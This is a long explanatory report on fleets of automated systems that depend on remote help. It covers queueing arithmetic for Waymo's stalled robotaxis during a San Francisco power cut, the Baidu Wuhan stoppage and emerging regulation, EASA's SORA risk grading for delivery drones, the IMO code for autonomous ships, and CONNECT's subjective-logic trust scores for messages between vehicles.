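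Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests, and it is unclear whether lost connections contributed much. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written soon after the event, considered three explanations: the cars had lost contact, they had rejected the advice they received, or Waymo had no good way to manage requests beyond its capacity. The third fits Waymo's account best. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, similarly called the incident an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

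A calculation illustrates how suddenly remote help can run out. Suppose 800 cars share 20 agents and each answer takes one minute. These inputs are invented, because Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help or how long an answer takes. The number of agents is roughly proportional to Waymo's staffing in February 2026, when it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars.

The agents can help 20 cars a minute, which is enough to help each car once every 40 minutes. If the cars need help less often than that, there is almost no queue. If each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving, it then stands still for 30 minutes waiting for an agent.

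| Driving time between requests (illustrative) | Wait, including the answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 minute | 7 |
| 1 hour | 1 minute | 13 |
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 400 |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 600 |

When each car needs help every 20 minutes instead of every hour, the wait becomes 20 times as long. If requests arrive at random and each car suddenly starts to need help every ten minutes, about 380 cars will be waiting ten minutes later. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after the surge began.

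Doubling the number of agents from 20 to 40 would still leave half the fleet waiting. Eliminating the queue would take about 73 agents, slightly more than Waymo had on duty worldwide. If the cars could handle most dark junctions alone and ask for help only once an hour, the original 20 agents would be enough.

If the network fails completely, staffing makes no difference. Every car that needs help stays where it is, so about 500 of the 800 would be stuck after ten minutes and 760 after half an hour.

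An analysis that considers one vehicle at a time can miss the risk of many cars getting stuck at once. Suppose the manufacturer shows that a car is stuck for no more than one thousandth of the time. If the 800 cars got stuck independently, the chance of finding ten or more stuck at the same moment would be about one in 70 million. But one power cut a year that strands 600 cars for three hours would use only about a quarter of the fleet's permitted time, so the fleet could still meet its target even if the stranded cars blocked traffic across the city for an evening.

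The figures that companies publish are not much use for this calculation. Average one-way transmission delays in the senator's report range from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. The median for Waymo's American centres is about 150 milliseconds, while the shortest stop that California counts is two minutes. Transmission delay matters a great deal in remote driving, when somebody has to brake for a pedestrian, but for a car waiting at a junction, the time until an agent is free matters more. That time depends on how often cars request help, which all seven companies refused to disclose.

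### Stoppages in 2026

Another mass stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. It affected at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, a traffic police officer said in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some cars stopped on expressways. Passengers were stranded for hours, and videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stationary cars, although police reported no injuries, according to Wang (2026) in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

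Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) blames dependence on centralised cloud systems. That is plausible, since so many cars stopped at once without any reported power cut. But the police reported only a suspected "system failure", which could mean a server fault, a network fault or a bad software update, and each would need a different remedy.

The Chinese authorities responded by suspending new robotaxi licences and stopping companies from adding cars to their fleets, as Semafor reported in *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

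Before approving Waymo's expansion in August 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders. San Diego's public transport operator had objected that stopped robotaxis could block its buses and trams, citing the San Francisco power cut. In the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff ruled this objection out of scope, so the approval did not depend on whether the cars would block streets in the next power cut. Staff could only check whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements, and the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for the safety of the cars on the road.

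San Francisco had another of what KQED (2026) called a "traffic meltdown" involving Waymo during the city's Fourth of July celebrations. The mayor then asked the state for new standards, including proof that driverless cars are ready for large crowds and unusual traffic.

Waymo seems to have been better prepared for the heavy rain that flooded streets on 18 November. It followed the forecast, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). At least two cars still got into trouble, and one blocked a flooded junction. Withdrawing cars early is sensible, but Waymo would have no forecast to act on before an earthquake.

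### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo could mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there would have more context and ask for fewer confirmations. It had also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. At the March hearing, it described more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It did not commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" messages, which tell robotaxi companies to keep away from an emergency.

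Reducing the number of requests is the most promising of these changes because the queue forms so abruptly. But it also removes a human check from some crossings, so Waymo needs good evidence that the cars can manage alone. At the hearing, Waymo said that its cars had crossed the 7,000 dark junctions without incident. That would put the incident rate below about one in 2,300 crossings with 95 per cent confidence, using the standard rule of dividing three by the number of trials. This limit is modest, and it applies to cars that could ask for help and may have done so at the hardest junctions.

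Police directed traffic at some junctions during the power cut, and a car then has to obey the officer rather than treat the dark signal as a four-way stop. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The remedy is a software update. The recall also shows that the fleet had grown by about half since February, so a future surge in requests for remote help could be larger by a similar proportion.

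### Is a stopped car a safe car?

Engineers have good reasons to make a car stop when its software can't reliably determine what to do next. Stopping keeps the car from driving into a pedestrian or wrongly entering a junction, which could kill somebody. If a single robotaxi waits two minutes for advice on an ordinary evening, it only annoys a few drivers.

However, that reasoning leaves out where the car stops and how many others have stopped nearby. An ambulance can usually get around one car, but perhaps not around a junction full of them. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to release them in a particular order. The harm per car therefore rises with the number of stopped cars. San Francisco's agencies are most worried about an earthquake, when fires could break out while stopped cars block evacuation routes.

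A driverless vehicle that cannot continue must reach a stable, stopped state called a "mitigated risk condition". Smith has argued for years that SAE's definition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that stops in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as level 3, because it still depends on a person to resolve the situation. Several companies told the senator's office that their cars pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. Pulling over is a much better fallback than stopping in the lane, provided that the car can reach the roadside without remote help.

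Stopping is a good immediate response to danger, but a robotaxi should not stay stopped for half an hour. If it gets no answer from remote staff, it should be able to clear the junction and park by itself, even if it then goes no further. This carries some risk because the car has to move while uncertain. But turning into a side street at walking pace is generally less dangerous than crossing a busy junction, and the car can do it without permission to continue the trip.

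### Rules for help that does not arrive

The UN rules approved in June 2026 contain general safety duties but little about remote support. The draft of UN Regulation 185 mentioned "remote" 19 times and defined only remote termination, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in May the drafting group listed remote assistance and connectivity among the topics the first version had not addressed.

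A regulator could try to use the draft's duty not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. Under British guidance, normal behaviour, such as slowing for traffic lights or waiting to turn, does not breach that duty. Blocking a junction for 20 minutes where the traffic lights are out is hardly normal, but the guidance covers how a vehicle interacts with the traffic around it and doesn't address 100 cars that each stop for a tolerable time and together close a district.

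Another piece of British guidance, on obeying police and other road-safety staff, could even increase dependence on a network. It would let manufacturers rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive the car. Remote intervention fails if the connection is lost, and letting officers drive requires emergency workers to move robotaxis, which San Francisco officials say is not their job.

Three initiatives from the second half of 2026 address remote support more directly:

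- **The UK** wants the UN group to agree on the four categories and their definitions first, in a supplement that adds no new requirements. It would then consider requirements for how a vehicle performs when expected remote support does not arrive. A separate British paper raises open questions about what counts as a mitigated risk condition and what has to happen after a car reaches one.
- **The European Commission** proposes that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. It also wants to divide responsibilities between the manufacturer that designs the system and the operator that runs it, which matters if a different company employs the remote staff.
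- **NHTSA** opened a public docket on 31 July 2026 to collect comments on new voluntary guidance. Possible chapters cover remote assistance and dealing with emergency responders. This would be the first update since 2017, according to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, so the final version is unlikely to appear before then.

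The British and European proposals complement each other. If cars can park without help, the company has fewer to recover, and a recovery plan covers those that fail to park. Neither proposal yet limits how long a car may wait or how many may be stuck at once.

From July 2026, California law requires companies to connect first responders with a human operator within 30 seconds, KQED reports. An outsider can check this by timing a call. The rule would have spared dispatchers much of their time on hold in December, but a quick answer does not help move a car if the operator has no way to move it.

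San Francisco's agencies want the requirements for emergency plans to grow with the size of the fleet and the area it serves. Unlike the UN rules, this would sort systems by risk according to their scale, so ten robotaxis and 1,000 identical ones could face different demands. Scale is the right basis for this hazard because a larger fleet can do far more damage to a city's emergency services, even if the software in each car is equally good.

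The agencies also want companies to test their plans with the city, in discussion exercises and, where requested, on the road. A regulator could add a test to the safety case in which the company simulates its whole fleet during a blackout, disconnects every car from remote staff simultaneously, and reports how many traffic lanes are still blocked after ten minutes.

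## Drones: risk scores and the command link

San Francisco's agencies want the requirements for robotaxi companies to increase with the harm their fleets could do. European aviation authorities already regulate drone flights this way. A company that wants to deliver parcels over a town has to estimate how many people a falling drone could hit and how likely the drone is to meet another aircraft. These estimates set the flight's risk grade, which determines how much the company has to prove.

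The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for assessing medium-risk drone flights, which EU law calls the "specific" category. It comes from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators. Low-risk flights need no authorisation, and drones that carry people need certification much as other aircraft do.

The current version is 2.5, which JARUS published as *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024). EASA adapted it for Europe and brought it into force through *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). Version 2.0 formally remains in force, but countries are phasing it out. Norway's aviation authority, for example, planned to accept new applications under 2.0 only until the end of March 2026 (*Overgang til SORA 2.5*, 2025). The UK has its own version, and *Navigating UK SORA* (sUAS News, 2026) reports that the regulator revised it with effect from 1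 October 2026.

The example below follows the EU text of SORA version 2.5, in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). SORA is guidance, so an operator may propose another method, but EU law requires a risk assessment and an authorisation for these flights.

SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions with crewed aircraft, the limit is one per 10 million flight hours where pilots are mostly responsible for avoiding each other, and one per billion where air traffic controllers separate them. According to the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, JARUS chose these figures so that drones would pose no more risk to people not involved in the flight than crewed aviation does.

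### From a suburb to a grade

Suppose a company's delivery drone measures 2.5 metres across, weighs 20 kilograms and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. It will fly at about 100 metres, out of its pilot's sight, over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre at the densest point of the route. The company starts with the ground risk class, which it can read from a table. These are the columns for smaller drones:

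| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody except those involved | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

The drone starts in class 6. Flying slowly would not lower the class, because the table uses the design's maximum speed. EASA assumes that a crash endangers 6.5 square metres for the smallest drones, 65 for the next size and 650 for the one after that. Most of the population bands also differ by a factor of ten, so each extra point means roughly ten times as many people in danger per crash.

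The company can then subtract points for measures that reduce the danger. A point is worth a reduction of about 90 per cent. Our company claims two:

- **Sheltering (−1).** Most people in a suburb are usually indoors, and a drone under 25 kilograms generally can't break through a roof.
- **A parachute (−1).** The designer needs evidence that it makes a crash about 90 per cent less dangerous. No single failure may both bring the drone down and make the parachute less effective.

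That leaves a final ground risk class of 4. The sheltering point is easier to question than the other one. It rests on research that found people generally spend at most a tenth of their time outdoors. EASA accepts that average at any time of day, but a company that delivers on sunny Saturday afternoons will fly over many people in their gardens.

Air risk has four classes, from class a (almost no crewed aircraft) to class d (many). Suppose the authority's map of collision risk puts the route in class b, where an encounter is unlikely but possible. The company then needs a basic way to detect and avoid other aircraft. At this height, avoiding them would mostly mean descending quickly.

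The two classes together give the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which represents how confident the authority needs to be that the flight will stay under control. Each class implies a minimum grade, and the stricter one applies:

| Minimum SAIL | Final ground risk class | Air risk class |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 or less | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | – |
| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | – |
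| VI | 7 | d |

The ground risk requires SAIL III and the air risk only SAIL II, so the delivery flight is SAIL III. The method takes the higher of the two levels and doesn't add the risks together, although people often describe the SAIL as a combined score. A flight with a high ground risk and a moderate air risk can therefore get the same grade as one with the same ground risk in empty airspace.

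The grade sets the level of proof for 17 safety objectives. At a low level, the company or the drone's designer usually just declares that it meets the objective. A medium level generally requires supporting evidence, and at a high level the authority or a body it appoints checks the claim. The weaker of the measure's quality and the proof's quality decides the level, so an excellent training programme supported only by a declaration counts as low.

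At SAIL III, one objective (operating procedures) is high, nine are medium and six are low, and the company need not show compliance with the one remaining objective. The company must also limit the danger if the drone flies away. EASA uses a drone of this size and speed as an example, and concludes that the lowest level of containment is enough if no crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within a kilometre. A football match with 60,000 spectators beside the route would raise the requirement to medium, which means that no single failure may take the drone beyond its safety buffer.

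The company collects all this in a portfolio that serves as its safety case. In July 2026, the Spanish operator CATUAV announced the country's first SAIL III authorisation, for deliveries over urban areas beyond the pilot's sight. Its statement, published by sUAS News as *BCN Drone Center Secures Spain’s First SAIL III Authorization* (2026), describes nearly a year of work with the manufacturer, the regulator and others.

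### A denser suburb

If the densest point on the route had 6,000 people per square kilometre instead of 3,000, the drone would move down one row in the first table, from class 6 to class 7. The same two deductions would then put it in class 5, and the flight would become SAIL IV.

Ten of the 17 objectives become stricter, and none remains at the low level. The change affects manufacturers most. Up to SAIL III, the authority may accept the designer's own statement that the drone complies. At SAIL IV, EASA must verify the design, and at SAIL V and VI the drone needs a type certificate, as airliners do.

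Other single changes to the original flight have these effects:

| Change | Final ground risk class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | III |
| 400 people per km² | 3 | II |
| No parachute | 5 | IV |
| Drone measures 3.2 m | 5 | IV |
| Air class c | 4 | IV |
| Air class d | 4 | VI |

In air class c, a better parachute would not lower the grade, because the air risk alone requires SAIL IV. The company would do better to look for a route or time of day with less air traffic.

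### When the command link drops

The pilot monitors the drone and sends it instructions over a command link. If that link fails, the pilot can no longer intervene, but EASA treats this as a loss of control only if the outcome depends mostly on luck or no prepared procedure can deal with the situation. A drone that detects the lost link, follows a stored route home and lands is still under control because it has carried out a procedure. Continuing with no plan counts as a loss of control even if the drone hits nobody.

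The operator therefore has to list the outside systems the flight relies on, work out how each could deteriorate, and decide how the crew or the drone will detect the problem and what happens next. A link that delivers commands five seconds late can be as dangerous as a complete outage if the pilot is steering by hand.

A robotaxi that loses contact with its remote helpers can stop and wait, but a drone uses up its battery while it hovers. If our drone loses its link four kilometres from base and returns at 20 metres per second, it needs 200 seconds of power and, in most designs, a working satellite position. The return procedure then depends on satellite navigation instead of the command link, so the company also needs a plan for losing the satellite signal.

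Two of the 17 objectives cover these connections directly. One covers the command link and any other radio link needed for safe flight. The other covers outside services, such as mobile networks, satellite navigation, drone traffic management and, where there is no backup generator, mains electricity.

| SAIL | Command link | Outside services |
|---|---|---|
| I | No proof required | The operator declares that they are adequate |
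| II | Operator and designer declare that it is adequate and that the pilot can monitor it | As above |
| III | As above, with the designer following EASA's published method | Evidence for the whole flight, and monitoring |
| IV | EASA verifies the design | Demonstrated performance, which the authority checks |
| V and VI | EASA type certificate, and a licensed radio band | As above |

EASA lists four main measures of a link's performance: roughly, how long an exchange may take, how likely the link is to be available when the pilot needs it, how likely it is to last until the exchange is complete, and how likely the message is to arrive without an undetected error. The objective sets no figures for them, because different flights need different links. A pilot who steers by hand needs a response within a fraction of a second, but a drone on a stored route may be able to wait several seconds.

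At low grades, monitoring can be as simple as an alert when the signal becomes weak. The alert is useful only if it comes early enough for the pilot to act.

### What a mobile network would have to prove

Many delivery companies would like to use the public mobile network for the command link, because it already covers most suburbs. EASA accepts licensed mobile bands even at high grades, although some flights may need bands reserved for aviation. The main difficulty is proving that the network meets the requirements for the link.

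At SAIL II, the company could declare that the network is good enough, though the authority might ask why. At SAIL III it needs evidence, which may be a contract committing the network operator to a certain quality of service. But a contract that refunds a month's fees after an outage does not show that outages are rare. At SAIL IV the company has to demonstrate the performance of a network whose masts it does not own.

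Mobile operators design their networks mainly for people on the ground. A drone at 100 metres can have a direct line of sight to many distant masts whose signals interfere with one another, so a coverage map for pedestrians is weak evidence of the signal at that height. The company could fly the route and measure the signal, but the results might not hold during a street festival or after the operator adjusts a mast.

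Average availability can mislead here, as with a robotaxi fleet. A network that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year, and a drone on a stored route may cope with that downtime as thousands of two-second gaps but not as one long failure.

The amount of testing also grows quickly. In one of its notes, EASA suggests a limit at SAIL III of one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours, caused by either the drone or its outside systems. Even if the network were allowed to cause all of these losses, the company would need about 30,000 flight hours without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that the network stays within the limit. At SAIL IV, the same reasoning gives 300,000 hours.

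A cheaper solution is to design the drone so that it can reliably get home or land safely without the network. The objective on outside services applies to those whose loss would directly lead to a loss of control, so the company can then argue that it does not cover the network. The company can also test this claim much more easily, by deliberately cutting the link a few hundred times in different places. Since a contract cannot prevent a power cut, this also seems to be the better engineering choice.

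It doesn't solve the problem of scale. If the network fails while 20 drones are in the air, all 20 may return to the same depot together. EASA recommends looking for failures that affect several drones at once when drones fly in relation to one another, as in a light show. But SORA does not yet cover collisions between drones, and companies that fly many drones at the same time are expected to have their own plan for keeping them apart.

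### No score for the software

The SAIL calculation is based on the drone's size and speed, the people below, the aircraft nearby and the measures that reduce those risks. It does not depend on how the drone makes decisions, so two identical drones on the same route could get the same grade even if a pilot directed one and a neural network chose every manoeuvre of the other. EASA's AI levels, which grade software by its authority, are not used in the calculation.

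EASA defines an autonomous flight as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. Such a flight can have fewer objectives to meet. One objective requires automatic protection against pilot commands that would push the drone beyond its safe limits. It does not apply if the operator shows that the pilot is not in the loop. This exemption is logical because there are no pilot errors to guard against, but no objective specific to machine decisions replaces the one that is dropped.

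None of the 17 objectives requires an explanation of a particular decision either. The closest is a note on SAIL II drones with new or complex features that the designer has little experience of, which requires a short written justification with diagrams and a description of how the system works. For a neural network, this could explain what the component is for without explaining why it selected a particular landing spot. From SAIL II upwards, the displays and controls must also be clear and not confuse the crew. This helps the pilot use the drone but need not explain the drone's decisions.

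Learned software can still affect the grade indirectly. An operator may subtract a ground risk point if the crew or the system can see most of the area below and steer the drone away from people. Cameras on the drone can provide this view, and nothing prevents a neural network from interpreting the images. For our delivery flight, subtracting that extra point would reduce the ground risk class from 4 to 3 and the grade from SAIL III to SAIL II. Six objectives would then require no proof, including the one on designing the drone for safety and reliability.

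EASA requires such equipment to detect people reliably, but lets each national authority decide what proof is acceptable. An authority that accepted a good average detection rate could therefore award the risk-score point to a system that misses people in dark clothing at dusk. It would be sensible to require stronger evidence when the detector uses machine learning.

The argument for leaving software out is that a falling drone is equally dangerous whatever made it fall. This is the black-box argument again, and it works best at low SAIL grades, where enough test flying is possible. But at SAIL V and VI, EASA requires a recognised development standard for software whose errors could contribute to the most serious failures, so developers again face the problem of tracing a network's behaviour to its requirements.

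### How precise is a SAIL?

Critics object that risk scores turn rough guesses into exact-looking numbers. EASA writes that the SAIL "is not quantitative", yet it links the grades to failure rates. For example, to support SAIL III by test flying, the designer needs at least 3,000 hours without a loss of control, which corresponds to a limit of one loss of control per 1,000 hours. For SAIL IV the limit is one per 10,000 hours.

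These figures make it possible to check the result for the delivery flight. A crash endangers an area of 65 square metres, which contains 0.195 people on average at a density of 3,000 people per square kilometre. Sheltering and the parachute each divide the risk by ten, leaving about 0.002 deaths per crash. At one crash per 1,000 hours, that is about two deaths per million flight hours, or about twice the target.

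The flight may still be acceptable. The calculation uses the densest point on the route and the crash area of a slightly larger drone, so the real figure is probably lower. But the same row of the table covers 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre, and the calculated result rises from about 0.3 to 3 deaths per million hours over that range. The grade is therefore correct only to within a factor of about three, even if every assumption behind it holds.

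The width of the bands matters more because crossing a boundary can have large consequences. A rise from 4,900 to 5,100 people per square kilometre barely changes the danger, but this drone then needs verification by EASA instead of a designer's declaration.

The map can have the same effect. Version 2.5 uses measured population density where 2.0 used descriptions such as "populated area", and EASA calls this the main change in the ground risk assessment. According to *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, by the consultancy Egis, the operator FlyingBasket found that a finer map can artificially raise the density and with it the SAIL. Suppose a block of flats with 120 residents stands on one hectare, and another 60 people live on the three hectares around it. On a map with 100-metre squares, the densest square has 12,000 people per square kilometre, and our flight is SAIL IV. With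 200-metre squares, the density is 4,500 and the flight is SAIL III.

EASA has largely dealt with this by recommending a map scale for each flying height. For flights up to about 150 metres, the map squares should be 200 metres wide, and operators with a finer map should smooth it to that size. The answer still depends on a convention, but all operators can use the same convention.

SORA's main benefit is that a company can calculate its grade before it buys a drone, and two authorities with the same map should arrive at the same result. If they don't, they can identify the row where they differ. Under the UN rules for driverless vehicles, by contrast, each manufacturer has to argue for its own interpretation of a careful driver. SORA also lets an outsider check part of an operator's claim. A SAIL II operator that completes 3,000 hours without losing control may use that record to apply for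 SAIL III over denser areas if all other conditions stay the same.

On balance, the benefit outweighs the false precision, provided that authorities use the grade to decide how much evidence to demand and look more closely at flights near a boundary. A bigger weakness is that the score does not account for learned software or fleet size. Because the target is set per flight hour, it does not become stricter as a fleet grows. A company with 1,000 drones that each fly 1,000 hours a year could kill almost one person every year and still meet it.

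### Ships with a master on shore

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships. The advanced draft also covered such ships when they have a crew on board, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*.

The code is "goal-based", and IMO describes the goal in *New international framework will regulate ships* as the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. A conventional ship's crew can still steer from the bridge when the satellite link fails, so a ship under shore control would need another way to stay equally safe during an outage.

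The code also gives the master overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026). If the link fails, a master ashore could therefore be responsible for a ship that he or she can neither observe nor command. The drone pilot in the suburb has the same problem, but usually for minutes, whereas a ship in mid-ocean may be out of contact for much longer.

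SORA and the maritime code are both guidance, but their legal effects differ greatly. A drone company cannot make its deliveries until an authority has accepted its SORA risk assessment. The maritime code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a non-mandatory instrument, so in late 2026 it binds a shipowner only if a national authority chooses to apply it, although existing conventions on safety at sea still apply. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). A working group was due to start planning in December 2026 how to collect experience with the voluntary code.

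## Connected vehicles: calculating trust in received data

The rules for drones and ships deal mainly with links that fail. A working link can also be dangerous, because the data it carries may be wrong. Suppose a lorry blocks a car's view, and a vehicle ahead of the lorry reports by radio that it is braking hard. The car should brake before its own sensors detect anything if the report is true, but braking hard on a motorway in response to a false report could cause a crash.

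A digital signature shows that a message came from a registered sender and that nobody altered it on the way. The message can still be wrong, because a vehicle that has a faulty position sensor or is controlled by an attacker can sign incorrect data. CONNECT, an EU-funded project that ran from September 2022 to August 2025, developed a way for a vehicle to calculate how far it can trust a message's content. The project had 16 partners from eight countries, according to *Trustworthy data is key to rolling out automated vehicles*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

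### Actual and required trust

CONNECT's software compares the actual trust level of a piece of data with the required trust level. The actual level is the car's current estimate of how reliable the data is. The required level is the minimum for using the data for a given purpose, so automatic braking might require a higher level than a dashboard warning. *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), a white paper from 5GAA, an association of car and telecoms companies, builds on CONNECT. It calls both levels "trustworthiness" levels, although the actual level is an estimate and therefore a form of trust.

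Some of the evidence exists before the journey, such as safety certificates and the strength of the encryption. The rest comes from checks during the drive:

- Did the sender's computer start with unmodified software?
- Has an intrusion detector raised an alarm?
- Is the message plausible, given the sender's earlier messages and what the car's own sensors detect?

In the presentation *Automotive Trust Models*, Kargl (2022), the project's scientific lead, argues that practically every safety and security process can contribute evidence. Some evidence matters more, so *WIP* (Hermann, Trkulja and colleagues, 2024), a work-in-progress paper from the project, weights each protection by how much risk it removes. In its example, which uses invented risk levels, a car computer starts with 18 points of risk. Protecting the messages between the car's computers with the MACsec protocol lowers the risk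 to 10 points, while checking the software at start-up lowers it only to 14, so MACsec gets a weight of 0.30 and the start-up check 0.15.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

CONNECT calculates trust with subjective logic, an extension of probability theory that keeps track of how much evidence supports an estimate. An opinion about a statement, such as "this vehicle's warnings are true", has three parts:

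- Belief, b, is the share of the opinion that rests on supporting evidence.
- Disbelief, d, is the share that rests on opposing evidence.
- Uncertainty, u, is the share for which evidence is missing.

The three always add up to 1. The calculation also needs a base rate, a, which is the probability the car would assign if it had no evidence. The usual default is 0.5. The expected probability that the statement is true is then:

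P = b + a·u

If the car has r supporting and s opposing observations, the formulas are:

b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a conventional weight for the lack of evidence, and it matters less as observations accumulate. With no observations, uncertainty is 1.

Suppose the car has already checked nine reports from the braking vehicle against its own sensors, which confirmed eight and contradicted one. Belief is then 8/11 (0.727), disbelief is 1/11 (0.091) and uncertainty is 2/11 (0.182). With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is 0.727 + 0.5 × 0.182 = 0.818.

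The three parts contain information that a single probability leaves out. A vehicle that the car has never encountered and a vehicle that has been wrong in 100 of 200 reports both have an expected probability of 0.5. The car has no evidence about the first vehicle, which might be perfectly reliable, but it has good evidence that the second is not.

### A warning that another car passes on

Now suppose the car has no record of its own for the braking vehicle and gets this opinion from an intermediary, such as another car, that it trusts at 0.8. Subjective logic multiplies the belief and disbelief by 0.8 and turns the remainder into uncertainty, a step called trust discounting:

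1. Belief falls to 0.8 × 0.727 = 0.582.
2. Disbelief falls to 0.8 × 0.091 = 0.073.
3. Uncertainty rises to 1 − 0.582 − 0.073 = 0.345.
4. The expected probability is 0.582 + 0.5 × 0.345, or about 0.755.

If automatic braking requires a trust value of at least 0.8, the direct report passes and the relayed one fails, even though the braking vehicle has the same record in both cases. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) describes a similar model, in which each receiver multiplies the previous sender's judgement by its trust in that sender, and notes that this may cause the receiver to reject a true message.

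The verdict also depends on the base rate, which the nine observations do nothing to determine.

| Base rate | Direct report | Relayed report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.782, fails | 0.685, fails |
| 0.5 | 0.818, passes | 0.755, fails |
| 0.7 | 0.855, passes | 0.824, passes |
| 0.9 | 0.891, passes | 0.893, passes |

The direct report fails if the base rate is below 0.4, and the relayed report passes if the base rate is above about 0.63. At a base rate of 0.9, the relayed report scores slightly higher than the direct one, because discounting moves the result towards the base rate. A manufacturer could defend a high base rate by arguing that most warnings are genuine, or a low one by arguing that attackers lie when it would do the most harm.

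### Three thresholds instead of one

5GAA largely avoids this problem by setting separate limits for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The base rate then affects the verdict only indirectly, through discounting. In its braking example, the car decides whether position data from another vehicle is intact, meaning that nobody has tampered with it. The manufacturer derives the limits from its ordinary risk analysis:

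- **Belief must be at least 0.52.** The worst relevant risk is at level 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The manufacturer also chooses a baseline, here 0.2. The remaining 0.8 divides into five steps of 0.16, and level 3 is two steps above the baseline.
- **Disbelief may be at most 0.175.** A weighted average of the possible safety, economic and operational harm comes to 0.825, and the limit is 1 minus that figure.
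- **Uncertainty may be at most 0.4.** The system needs rigorous development but is poor at detecting attacks, which puts it at level 2 of 5 for acceptable uncertainty.

The relayed report has belief of 0.582, disbelief of 0.073 and uncertainty of 0.345, so it would pass under these limits, although the same data failed under a different kind of threshold.

For the actual level, the car in 5GAA's example combines two sources. It makes three checks of its own, on transmission errors, network disruption and whether the sender's programs run in isolation. It also uses the sender's opinion of its own sensor, discounted by how far the car trusts the sender. These are the published results when the sender's software passes its separate integrity check:

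| The car's own checks passed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Meets the required level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 0.77 | 0 | 0.22 | Yes |
| Two of three | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.23 | Yes |
| One of three | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.37 | No |
| None | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.37 | No |

Belief stays at 0.33 even when all three checks fail, because 5GAA assumes that the sender has complete and justified confidence in its own sensor. The example also leaves out accuracy, so a high score would not show that the position is right. An honest car whose satellite position is 20 metres off could pass every check.

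5GAA suggests that the car could brake at up to 8 metres per second squared on well-supported data, brake more gently on weaker data, or only notify the driver. It would even allow gentle braking, at up to 2 metres per second squared, when one of three checks passes, so the required level is not a strict minimum.

### When the warning or its evidence is late

The vehicles in the braking example communicate directly by radio, so a mobile network outage would not stop the warning. If the radio message itself is lost, the receiving car has no data to score. It cannot tell a lost warning from an empty road, and has to rely on its own sensors.

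The evidence can also be out of date. The braking vehicle repeats its warning every tenth of a second, but vs-uulm's *Trust Assessment Framework*, the public prototype from Ulm University, requests integrity evidence only once a second by default. A car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres in that time. An attacker who took over the sender just after a check could send several false warnings before the next check. More frequent checks would shorten this gap, but gathering and sharing evidence takes time, and 5GAA lists the delay as an open problem.

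### Three demonstrations and one strong result

CONNECT demonstrated its framework in three settings, as CORDIS reports:

- At intersections, vehicles and roadside computers shared data to avoid collisions. The French research institute IRT SystemX led this work.
- In cooperative cruise control, which the parts maker Denso led, cars used one another's data to follow at a steady distance.
- On real roads, Stellantis's Fiat research centre and the Technical University of Turin combined several data sources to detect slow-moving traffic.

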